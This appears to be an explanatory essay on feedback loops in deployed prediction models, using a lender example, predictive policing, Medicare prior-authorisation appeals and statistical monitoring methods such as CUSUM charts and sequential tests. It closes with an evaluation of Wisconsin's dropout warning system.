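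*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that the chance of graduating does jump at such a cut-off. It also notes that a single stable model can be very hard to compute even when one exists, and proposes using a mixture of models instead. This requires a training method with "no regret", which means that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the organisation picks one of its successive models at random for each case, the mixture becomes stable in the long run, however people respond to it.

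In the school example, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest ones would bring the predictions closer and closer to one half. They would sometimes fall just above it and sometimes just below, and about half the students would get help. The model would be stable on average, but two identical students could be treated differently because the school drew different models for them.

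### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it. The lender's 8% prediction is stable in this sense. Its average penalty under the Brier score is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. If the lender predicted 0% and priced its loans accordingly, only 4% of borrowers would default and the average penalty would be 0.04. The false prediction would score better because it would lead to fewer defaults.

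Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. They prove that stable and optimal models are close together when a model has little influence on the data and the loss is strongly convex. Stable and optimal models can also be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the largest loss of any model on its own data.

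An optimal model can be harmful too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an organisation can reduce its prediction errors either by learning about people as they are or by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. Steering would help the lender's borrowers, but a hospital could make its forecasts of death more accurate by refusing treatment to everyone it expected to die.

The lender cares more about profit than about prediction errors, and retraining may not maximise profit either. Suppose it loses £1,000 on each default. It earns £200 on each repaid loan if it sets the price for a 4% risk, and £220 if it sets the price for 8%. On 100 loans at the lower price, 94 borrowers repay and six default, for a profit of £12,800. At the higher price, 92 repay and eight default, for a profit of £12,240. The lower price is better for both the lender and its borrowers, but each round of retraining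 moves the lender further away from it. To find this out, the lender has to compare the causal effects of different prices.

### Predictive policing

Feedback can also distort an organisation's records without changing the events themselves. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagine a city with one police officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and the city repeats three steps every day:

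1. It draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, the city adds another ball of the same colour.

The share of black balls is the city's estimate of B's share of all crime. If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the correct estimate is 50%, but the urn's share settles at a random value that depends on the balls in it at the start and on luck in the early days. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

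If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B has 11/21, or about 52%, of the crime, but a city that assigns patrols based on where they discover crime ends up sending almost all of them to B. When 60% of patrols go to B, for example, they discover 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 crimes there for every 0.4 × 10 = 4 in A. B's share of new discoveries is therefore 62%, which is more than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps growing.

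Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the records. If 90% of patrols go to B, the city ignores 90% of the crimes that the officer discovers there and 10% of those in A. Over 1,000 days, the officer would find about 99 crimes in B and 10 in A. The city would keep an average of 9.9 from B and 9 from A, which gives B the correct share of 52% (9.9/18.9). The city could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, just as the lender gave different weights to borrowers it had accepted at different rates. Either way, both neighbourhoods must still get some patrols, because a neighbourhood with no patrols produces no records to correct.

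They tested the correction with data from Oakland, California. The two regions with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379 of them, but estimates of actual drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. Without the correction, the simulated city eventually sent all its patrols to that region. With it, the share settled close to 56.7%. The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changes to the program itself, although its predictions remained noisy.

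Police also learn about crime from residents' reports, which arrive regardless of where the officer is. These reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. If the city gives equal weight to reports and discoveries, the first Oakland region's share is about 60% under Ensign and colleagues' formula, still above the correct 56.7%.

All these results assume that patrols don't change the amount of crime, and that officers and residents record crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers record more offences in one neighbourhood for the same conduct, discarding records according to patrol rates will not fix the bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is skewed in practice and that their correction might fail as a result.

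### Retraining on accepted applicants only

The lender has both problems, because its prices affect repayment and it sees repayment only for the people it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies what happens when a lender keeps retraining its model under these conditions.

In the first example, decisions don't affect repayment, and every applicant would repay a loan. One applicant in ten is of type A and the rest are of type B. The model consists of a single number, zero or higher, and raising it increases the predicted repayment of type A and lowers that of type B by the same amount. With complete data, the best value is 0, which treats both types alike. But with any value above 0, the lender accepts only type A. They all repay, so retraining pushes the number up to the highest value allowed. The lender becomes increasingly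 certain that type B won't repay, and because it never lends to type B, it never gets the repayment data that would correct this error.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining on all applicants, using a range of possible repayment rates for those the lender refused. The training method scores each candidate model by roughly the worst loss that the range allows. They prove that, if retraining with complete data would satisfy Perdomo and colleagues' condition, the models produced by the new method eventually stay within a fixed distance of the stable model. This distance is smaller when the lender refuses fewer people or knows more about those it refuses. They don't prove that the models converge.

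The lender can narrow the ranges by assuming that similar applicants have similar repayment rates. If people with a certain credit score repay 70% of the time, and the rate can change by at most 5 percentage points between neighbouring scores, then people one score lower repay between 65% and 75% of the time.

In a simulation of lending based on American credit scores, 100,000 people applied in each of 400 rounds, and the lender's decisions changed their scores. The new method came closer than any competing method to the model that a lender with complete data would reach. The competing methods included retraining only on accepted applicants and reusing data from earlier rounds.

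In the runs that produced the main results, the lender knew the limit on how fast repayment can change between similar applicants. Overstating or understating that limit by half made almost no difference to the loss. A real lender with a strict threshold can't learn the limit from accepted applicants alone. In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants. The method is also designed to find the stable model, so in the pricing example it would at best help the lender find the 8%.

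### Testing for influence with random predictions

The lender can't find out whether its prices cause defaults by comparing borrowers in its high-risk and low-risk categories, because the model sorted borrowers into those categories by how likely they were to default. The high-risk group would default more even if prices had no effect.

Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore assign predictions at random. Half of the cases get one prediction and half get the other, regardless of their data, and everyone involved acts on the predictions as usual. Apart from the prediction, the two groups differ only by chance. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the prediction has influenced the outcome.

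They also calculate how many cases the test needs. Let a and b be the outcome rates in the two groups. For a chi-squared test, a standard way of comparing rates, the number of cases per group is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

The test statistic exceeds 3.841 by chance 5% of the time when the prediction has no effect. By the formula, distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 15% requires about 336 cases per group.

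That number is too low for most purposes, because the test would detect a real difference of this size only about half the time. A typical result would land exactly on the border of significance. To detect the difference 80% of the time, a common target, the lender would need roughly 680 cases per group. Smaller differences require many more cases. To distinguish the 6% and 8% default rates of its two price categories with the same reliability, the lender would need about 2,550 borrowers in each group. It approves enough people for that in a month, but would still have to wait a year for the result.

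Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the cases available. Their one real example shows how many cases detection can require. ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop, had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, although a position on a web page is only loosely comparable to a prediction about a person. They detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's fashion data but not in the women's. The effect in the men's data was so small that they detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 recommendations.

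The test assumes that labels are accurate and that outcomes are known before anyone has to draw a conclusion. It also compares only averages, so opposite effects can cancel. If a warning makes some borrowers more careful and leads others to give up, the default rate may not change even though the warning influenced many people. A significant difference is therefore good evidence of influence, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that there was no influence.

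Random predictions can also do harm. A hospital could not ethically choose between curative and palliative care at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if influence is hard to detect and experiments would be unethical, it may be wrong to use a model at all unless some other method can show whether it influences outcomes. A milder option for the lender is to offer the low-risk interest rate to a random half of its high-risk borrowers, so that nobody pays more than they otherwise would.

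Finding an influence doesn't show whether it is good or bad. To learn whether a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives only some doctors, chosen at random, access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Comparing patients before and after the model's introduction is less reliable, because other treatments may have changed in the meantime.

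If the default rates in the lender's experiment are 6% at the low price and 8% at the high price, and the high price never prevents a default, then the high price caused a quarter of the defaults among borrowers who were charged it. The lender can use that figure to set its prices, but can't tell from it which of those defaulters would have repaid at the low price.

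## Complaints and appeals as evidence of error

The lender learns about the people it accepts from experiments with interest rates, but it learns about wrong refusals mainly when a refused applicant objects and somebody reviews the file.

Suppose a self-employed applicant learns from the refusal letter that the lender recorded their income as £19,000. The applicant sends a tax return showing £31,000, and a reviewer finds that the software misread the original form. The lender discovers an error of fact within weeks, without making a loan or waiting for a default.

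An appeal rarely reveals that the model estimated a risk badly, because the reviewer has no better estimate. Of the applicants it first rejected, the lender will eventually observe repayment only for those who won an appeal and received a loan.

Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 refused applicants appeal and 210 win. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change, is 70%. If the reviewers judged all 300 cases correctly, the share of all 3,000 refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 7% (210), if the other 2,700 were all right, to 97% (2,910), if they were all wrong. As with the missing repayments, the records alone can't narrow this range.

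### The argument from a high overturn rate

Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a lawsuit over software that an American health insurer used to authorise care. The plaintiffs said that more than 90% of the denials were overturned after an appeal, and offered this as support for their claim that the software had a high error rate. The full argument runs:

1. Reviewers overturn a refusal only if it was wrong when the organisation made it.
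2. Refusals that nobody appeals are wrong about as often as those that people appeal.
3. Most refusals are therefore wrong.
4. If most refusals are wrong, the software is at fault.

American health insurance is an unusually good test of this reasoning because government reviewers once examined a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody had appealed.

### Medicare Advantage

More than half of the people covered by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, belong to Medicare Advantage plans run by private insurers. Nearly all these plans require prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment, for some services. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers decided 52.8 million requests that year and denied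 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (roughly 470,000), and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those (roughly 380,000). The reversals amount to about 9% of all denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in 2019 at 15 large insurers. Coding experts checked the denials against Medicare's rules, and physicians read the medical records when the answer depended on whether the patient needed the care. They concluded that 13% of the denied requests met the coverage rules. The overturn rate on appeal was above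 80% that year, so applying it to all denials would have overstated the share of wrongful denials about sixfold.

The 13% depends on the standard the reviewers used. Some insurers had applied stricter criteria of their own, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI scan, and the watchdog couldn't determine whether the regulator would allow this. The reviewers also worked only from the records that insurers supplied.

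In the same sample, only 3% of the denials were both mistaken under the coverage rules and reversed by the insurer within three months. Roughly three-quarters of the mistaken denials therefore still stood. The insurer reversed every mistaken denial that patients appealed, so the main obstacle to correcting the rest was that most patients never appealed.

### Who appeals

To appeal, a person has to know that it is possible, have time for it and expect to win. In Medicare Advantage, a doctor's office often appeals for the patient, so appeals also depend on how much paperwork that office can handle. If people appeal only when they have a strong case, the overturn rate will overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong.

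Figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, fit this explanation. KFF reports that in 2022 patients and providers appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. But among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser Permanente had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51%), so an operator can't correct for selection from the appeal rate alone.

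Because applicants choose whether to appeal, appeals can also miss errors. If the refusal letter doesn't mention the income figure, an applicant whose income the software misread has no reason to suspect a mistake. An applicant who was correctly refused by a narrow margin may still appeal. The unappealed refusals could then contain more errors than the appealed ones.

### New evidence

A reversal may also be based on documents that the organisation didn't have when it decided. Home Health Line reports that in a Medicare programme that reviews claims for home health care, the overturn rate at the first level of appeal rose from 35.4% in 2023 to 51.6% in 2024. The most common reason for a reversal was that the provider had supplied documents missing from the initial review.

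A refusal can be wrong even when it is reversed after new documents arrive. One patient in the 2019 sample had cancer and waited five weeks for a CT scan, which the insurer approved after the doctor appealed and sent more information. The physicians who later read the file found that the original request had contained enough information. In another case, the insurer denied a drug for lack of records that it already had.

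A tax return sent to the lender on appeal might show that the software misread the application, that the applicant typed the wrong figure, or that the applicant has since found a better job. Only a misreading is a fault in the software, and a new job doesn't make the original refusal wrong.

### Insurers that give in

Reversing a decision can be less risky than defending it. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse the denial before the case gets that far, because losing there would hurt a plan's official star rating. An insurer that expects few appeals can deny many requests and reverse the denials that patients contest.

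The table gives figures for 19 insurers in June 2024. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Care after a hospital stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The insurers faced the same independent review for all three kinds of care, yet they defended most of their contested hospital and rehabilitation denials. Cost may be the reason, because conceding a nursing case is cheaper. Traditional Medicare pays an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, compared with $43,000 for one in a long-term care hospital. The nursing denials may also have been less justified. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly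 All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes from the 95% rate that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care. That is very likely true, but the rate can't show how many patients were affected.

Appeal rules also complicate comparisons between programmes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the 2025 overturn rate at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage has the automatic independent review, which may explain part of its higher rate. The fall from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that Medicare Advantage denials improved, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers and weights each insurer by enrolment instead of by number of appeals. Insurers had to publish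 only percentages, so nobody can recalculate the figure from appeal counts.

### Reviewers who follow the software

New evidence and concessions can make a system look worse than it is, while reviewers who defer to it make it look better. Suppose the lender wrongly refused 210 of the 300 people who appeal, but its reviewers see the software's score first and notice only 70 of the mistakes. The overturn rate is then 23%, and the lender may conclude that its refusals are mostly sound. The range of 7% to 97% was too narrow, because the share of refusals that were wrong could be below 7% if some reversals were concessions, or above 97% if reviewers missed errors.

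The lender can test for deference by giving the same files to two groups of reviewers and hiding the score and the original decision from one of them. If that group overturns many more refusals, the score is probably influencing the other group.

### Which decisions were automated

Even if most denials were wrong, the software might not have caused the errors. The Medicare Advantage totals don't separate denials by software from denials by staff. In 2019 clinical staff reviewed the prior authorisation requests, and many of the mistaken denials resulted from the insurers' written criteria. A bill before Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI.

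naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processed half of the requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. Medicare Rights Center cites reporting by STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs. But that doesn't establish that software decided any particular case, and the overturn rate for all the insurers together was almost as high.

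### Platform moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users contest a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or make content less visible. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The 30% is not an error rate for automated moderation, because the totals cover moderation decisions in general and include only those that users contested.

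The success rate of appeals depends on what a platform counts as an appeal. Automattic, the owner of Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals in the second half of 2025, rejected 3,935 and classed 865 as duplicates. Its success rate is 42% if the duplicates are included and 47% if they are not.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (MLex, 2025) reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube in the period covered. The gap between 30% and three-quarters may reflect stricter reviewers, stronger cases among the people who go to an outside body, or both.

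DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* explains that users can also complain when a platform leaves up something they reported. Appeals can therefore reveal wrong approvals as well as wrong removals. The lender can't discover wrong approvals this way, because people don't appeal when they are given a loan.

### WISeR

In January 2026 the US government began a six-year trial called WISeR, which introduced prior authorisation for selected services in traditional Medicare in six states. Technology companies use AI to review the requests. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that busy clinicians often defer to the AI. Whether the denials are automated in practice depends on how often the clinicians overrule the AI.

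CMS's public description of the trial contains no counts of denials or appeals. In a June letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), members of Congress complained that the agency had not released comprehensive data, and asked for appeal and overturn rates in each state. The available figures come from companies and a lawsuit:

- In Texas, the reviewing company approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved more than half of those that had not passed at first, so they were not simply confirming refusals.
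- In Ohio, Innovaccer (2026) had logged 45,000 cases since May. It reported approving about 80% and dismissing about 22%, which can't both be shares of the same total.
- Records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS, show that two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them denied more than it approved.

None of these figures is an overturn rate, and such a rate would miss many reversals. Katten's *CMS Releases FAQ Discussing New WISeR Model* explains that a doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times. A formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the service and Medicare has refused the claim, so a doctor who gives up on the procedure has nothing to appeal. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, compared with other states, use of spinal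 steroid injections fell by 15% and use of the other affected services fell by 19.5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether patients had needed the care they didn't receive.

Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a company can earn money for a denial only if nobody overturns it on resubmission or appeal. This discourages denials that doctors are likely to contest, but the company can earn as much from a wrong denial that nobody contests as from a correct one. CMS also audits decisions, though EFF reports that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%.

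### Learning more from each appeal

An operator can learn much more by recording why each reversal happened. The lender might sort its 210 reversals like this:

| Reason for reversal | Cases | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Software misread a document | 60 | Find other files with the same kind of document |
| Lender misapplied its own policy | 20 | Rerun the rule on other refusals |
| Applicant sent new evidence | 80 | Check whether the form should have asked for it |
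| Lender conceded without a full review | 50 | Review the file before counting it as an error |

The lender can now confirm that it made errors in 80 of the 300 appealed decisions, or 27%, and still has 50 cases to examine. All 60 misread documents come from self-employed applicants. A search for similar files would identify all 200 refused applicants whose incomes the software misread, including 140 who never appealed.

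One insurer in the 2019 sample ran such a search after the watchdog requested a file. Its software had picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider and refused a $108 claim. The insurer found that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

Such searches find only the kinds of error that someone has already noticed. To find others, the lender can review a random sample of unappealed refusals. Its reviewers should not see the original score or know which files come from appeals. Suppose they check 200 of the 2,700 unappealed refusals and find 24 errors, or 12%. The 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so between 7.5% and 16.5% of the unappealed refusals were probably wrong. Adding the 80 confirmed errors, and counting anywhere from none to all of the 50 concessions as errors, gives an error rate of about 9% to 19% for all 3,000 refusals.

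## How much evidence shows that a system is failing

Each month the lender gets new figures from defaults, randomly approved loans and reviewed appeals. Those figures can look bad by chance in any month, so the lender needs a rule for when to act on them.

### Setting the rule in advance

The rule has to specify a measure, a comparison, a threshold and a response. The lender could measure the share of loans that default within twelve months and compare it with the 5% forecast. The threshold is the number of defaults at which the lender acts, and the response might be to have two analysts examine the model within a week. If the lender chooses these things after seeing the data, managers can pick a comparison that supports their existing opinion of the software. For example, a manager who likes it can pick a more lenient comparison, such as last year's 5.3%.

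Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose treating each check as a hypothesis test. If M₀ is a model's performance before release and M₁ its performance afterwards, the operator assumes that

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

until the data make this hard to believe. The tolerance τ is the largest drop the operator would accept. Without one, a large operator will react to trivial differences. Over a year this lender makes 84,000 loans, so a default rate of 5.2% would be 2.7 standard deviations above 5%, yet the extra 0.2 points may not justify a new model. Suppose, however, that the lender's margins are thin and it sets τ to zero.

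In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that grade the notes other AI systems write about patients. They want hospitals to set thresholds in advance. They also want monitoring reports to state which changes the monitoring can detect and how quickly. The absence of alarms is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected a failure.

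### Twelve tests a year

Each month the lender gets the final count of defaults among the 7,000 loans it made a year earlier. If it tests each count at the 5% level, a count above about 380 raises an alarm. A sound model passes one such test 95% of the time, but its chance of passing twelve independent tests is only 0.95¹², or 54%, so the lender has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. If it tests ten groups of borrowers separately each month, it runs 120 tests a year and is almost certain to get at least one false alarm.

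Testing all the loans to date each month, instead of only that month's loans, lowers the chance of a false alarm because the twelve results overlap, but the chance is still about one in five.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the twelve tests, which raises the monthly limit to about 398. This makes real failures harder to detect. If the true default rate is 6%, the chance of an alarm in the first month falls from 98% to 86%. If it is 5.4%, the chance falls from 46% to 14%.

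### Cumulative-sum charts

A monthly test ignores what happened in earlier months, so it is bad at detecting small, lasting increases. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excess over time. The lender keeps a running sum S and updates it each month with the new count of defaults, d:

new S = max(0, old S + d − 359).

The 359 is the expected 350 plus an allowance of 9, about half a standard deviation, so that small random excesses don't accumulate. The sum never falls below zero, so a run of good months can't offset a later deterioration. The lender acts when S passes 73, which is four standard deviations.

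| Month | Defaults | Defaults minus 359 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 346 | −13 | 0 |
| 2 | 358 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 371 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 368 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 377 | 18 | 39 |
| 6 | 374 | 15 | 54 |
| 7 | 379 | 20 | 74 |

The lender gets an alarm in month 7, although no month reached even the uncorrected limit of 380. The chart's sum was last at zero in month 2, which suggests that the trouble began around then.

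If the model is sound, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 28 years on average. If the default rate rises by one standard deviation, to 5.26%, the chart takes about eight months to detect the change, while the monthly test with a limit of 398 takes about 18 months. The monthly test detects large jumps sooner. At a default rate of 6%, it usually gives an alarm in the first month, while the chart usually gives one in the second.

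These figures again assume that borrowers default independently of one another. In a recession, the sum may pass 73 even if the model ranks borrowers as well as before. An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but the lender still has to find out what.

### A test that allows any number of looks

Other tests remain valid however often the lender checks the results and whenever it decides to stop. In one, the lender starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each loan. A default is 1.2 times as likely if the true default rate is 6% as if it is 5%, so the lender multiplies the score by 1.2 after each default. After each repaid loan, it multiplies the score by 0.94/0.95, or about 0.989.

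If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × (0.94/0.95) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1.

The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, because otherwise the average winnings would exceed the £1 stake. The lender can therefore check the score after every loan, for years, and act when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance that a sound model ever triggers an alarm.

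Suppose exactly 6% of borrowers default. The score is about 2.7 after 1,000 loans, 7.3 after 2,000 and 19.6 after 3,000. It passes 20 at about 3,020 loans, after about 181 defaults. A single test planned in advance for 3,000 loans would have needed only 170 defaults, so being able to check at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive. The lender must also wait until a loan's twelve months are over before adding it, or early defaults will push the score too high.

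The test works best when the true default rate is the one the lender designed it to detect. At a true rate of 5.5% the score hardly moves, because the data fit 5% and 6% about equally well. The lender can run several versions, aimed for example at 5.5%, 6% and 8%, and use their average, which still keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. A long good period also lowers the score, which delays detection if the rate later rises. After 3,000 loans with a 5% default rate the score is about 0.06, and if the rate then rises to 6%, the lender needs almost 5,900 more loans to reach 20. A CUSUM chart recovers faster because its sum can't go below zero, but it is certain to give a false alarm if the lender runs it for long enough. For operators running many tests at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend related methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

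### The cost of waiting and the cost of a false alarm

The 5% level is a convention, and a lender can do better by comparing costs. A default costs this lender £1,000 and a repaid loan earns it £200, so each additional default leaves it £1,200 worse off. At a 6% default rate there are 70 additional defaults a month, which cost £84,000. Suppose that investigating a sound model wastes £30,000. If p is the probability that the model is failing, investigating now is better than waiting another month when

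p × £84,000 > (1 − p) × £30,000,

which means when p is above 26%.

If one model in 50 has deteriorated to a 6% default rate and the rest are sound, a score of 20 raises the probability of failure from 2% to 29%, not to 95%. That is enough to justify investigating. Suppose switching to a stricter backup model would cost the lender £252,000 a month if the current model is sound and save it £84,000 a month if the model has deteriorated. The lender should then be at least 75% sure that the model has deteriorated before switching, which takes a score of about 147. It can apply both thresholds to the same data, using the higher one for the more expensive response.

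These sums count only the lender's money, not the loss to an applicant who is wrongly refused. In a hospital, patients may die while staff wait for more evidence that the sepsis software is failing. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, argue that the aim in such settings is to limit how many people a faulty model affects, so detecting the fault quickly matters more than estimating the model's performance precisely.

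### Failures in small groups

Suppose 350 of the 7,000 borrowers are self-employed, and their default rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The expected total number of defaults rises by only 17.5, so the uncorrected monthly test would miss the change about three times in four. Among the self-employed alone, the lender would see about 35 defaults where it expected 17.5, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

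Testing each group separately produces more false alarms, because there are more tests. If the lender tests 20 groups of this size and divides the 5% chance of a false alarm among them, the limit for each group is about 30 defaults, and the lender would still usually notice the doubling. In a group of 35 borrowers, a doubling raises the expected number of defaults from 1.75 to 3.5, which no monthly test can reliably detect. The lender would have to combine many months of data or accept more false alarms for that group.

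An average can hide rare but serious errors in the same way. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which clinicians and an AI grader label the same 100 notes as safe or unsafe. The grader passes five notes that the clinicians call unsafe and rejects five that they call safe, so they agree on 90% of the notes. The grader has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five.

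### Monitoring when treatment prevents the event

All these tests compare predictions with outcomes, so a treatment that works can set off an alarm, as at the heart clinic. Feng and colleagues study this problem with a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, which a follow-up appointment may prevent.

One answer is to watch only the patients who got no extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show when this is sound. The model's overall error rate among untreated patients is misleading, because most of them had low scores. Comparing predicted with observed risk at each score is valid under either of two conditions:

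- Among patients with the same score, outcomes are missing at random, as reject inference assumes. If the score says 30%, about 30% of the untreated patients should return.
- Doctors do choose whom to treat partly by risks that the score misses, but the resulting bias stays constant. If they always pick out the frailer patients, perhaps only 25% of the untreated ones return. A later rise from 25% to 35% still reveals a rise of ten points.

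The second condition fails if doctors begin to distrust the model and rely more on their own judgment, which may happen just when the model is getting worse. In a simulation of the worst case, where both changes happened at once, the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%.

Even when a condition holds, there may be too few untreated patients to reveal a failure quickly. The 2022 paper simulates doctors who treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the simulated hospital took much longer to notice than when doctors ignored the score. Withholding the score for a random group of patients, as Liley and colleagues proposed, would supply the missing evidence where doing so is ethical.

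The same researchers tried their method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea after anaesthesia, began monitoring in December 2019 and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm came in late 2020, although the chart suggested the change had begun in May. The cause could have been new rules for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic, or the effects of COVID-19 itself. In a second run, they retrained the model after every ten patients, monitored it from October 2020 and got no alarm. The retrained model's AUROC was still only 0.63, so it was poor at distinguishing patients who would have nausea from those who would not.

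In the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues compared several ways of monitoring the readmission model in simulations where patients' risk suddenly rose. A method that ignored treatment detected the change fastest when risk rose for all patients, but was among the slowest in some other cases. The best of the methods that accounted for treatment checked whether predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. It doesn't need randomised treatment, but it can also raise an alarm because a model was poorly calibrated from the start. Randomising treatment helped only when the change affected patients who got the less common treatment.

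### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A model can predict accurately without helping anyone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a system that Wisconsin ran from 2012 to 2023 to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk, and the state advised schools to help the high-risk group first.

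Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The risk scores were too pessimistic, but they ranked pupils well overall, with an AUROC of 0.80.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the warnings helped. The system labelled a pupil high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5%. Pupils just below and just above that line were almost alike except for the label, so a jump in the graduation rate at the line would be the label's effect. Among 1,888 pupils within one point of the line, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with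 a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6. A moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

The system may therefore have done a lot of good or none at all. If the true effect is 4.8 points, a study would need about four times as many pupils near the line to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result also weakens Farina and Perdomo's Wisconsin example of a jump at a cut-off. The result applies only to pupils near the line, not to those with the lowest scores, who may have needed help most.

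The result may have been weak because schools lacked the money and guidance to act on a warning. Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed to score individual pupils. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts, and the state could identify a group at least as suitable for help from data on schools and districts alone. The researchers assume here that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, and they warn against applying their argument to places unlike Wisconsin.

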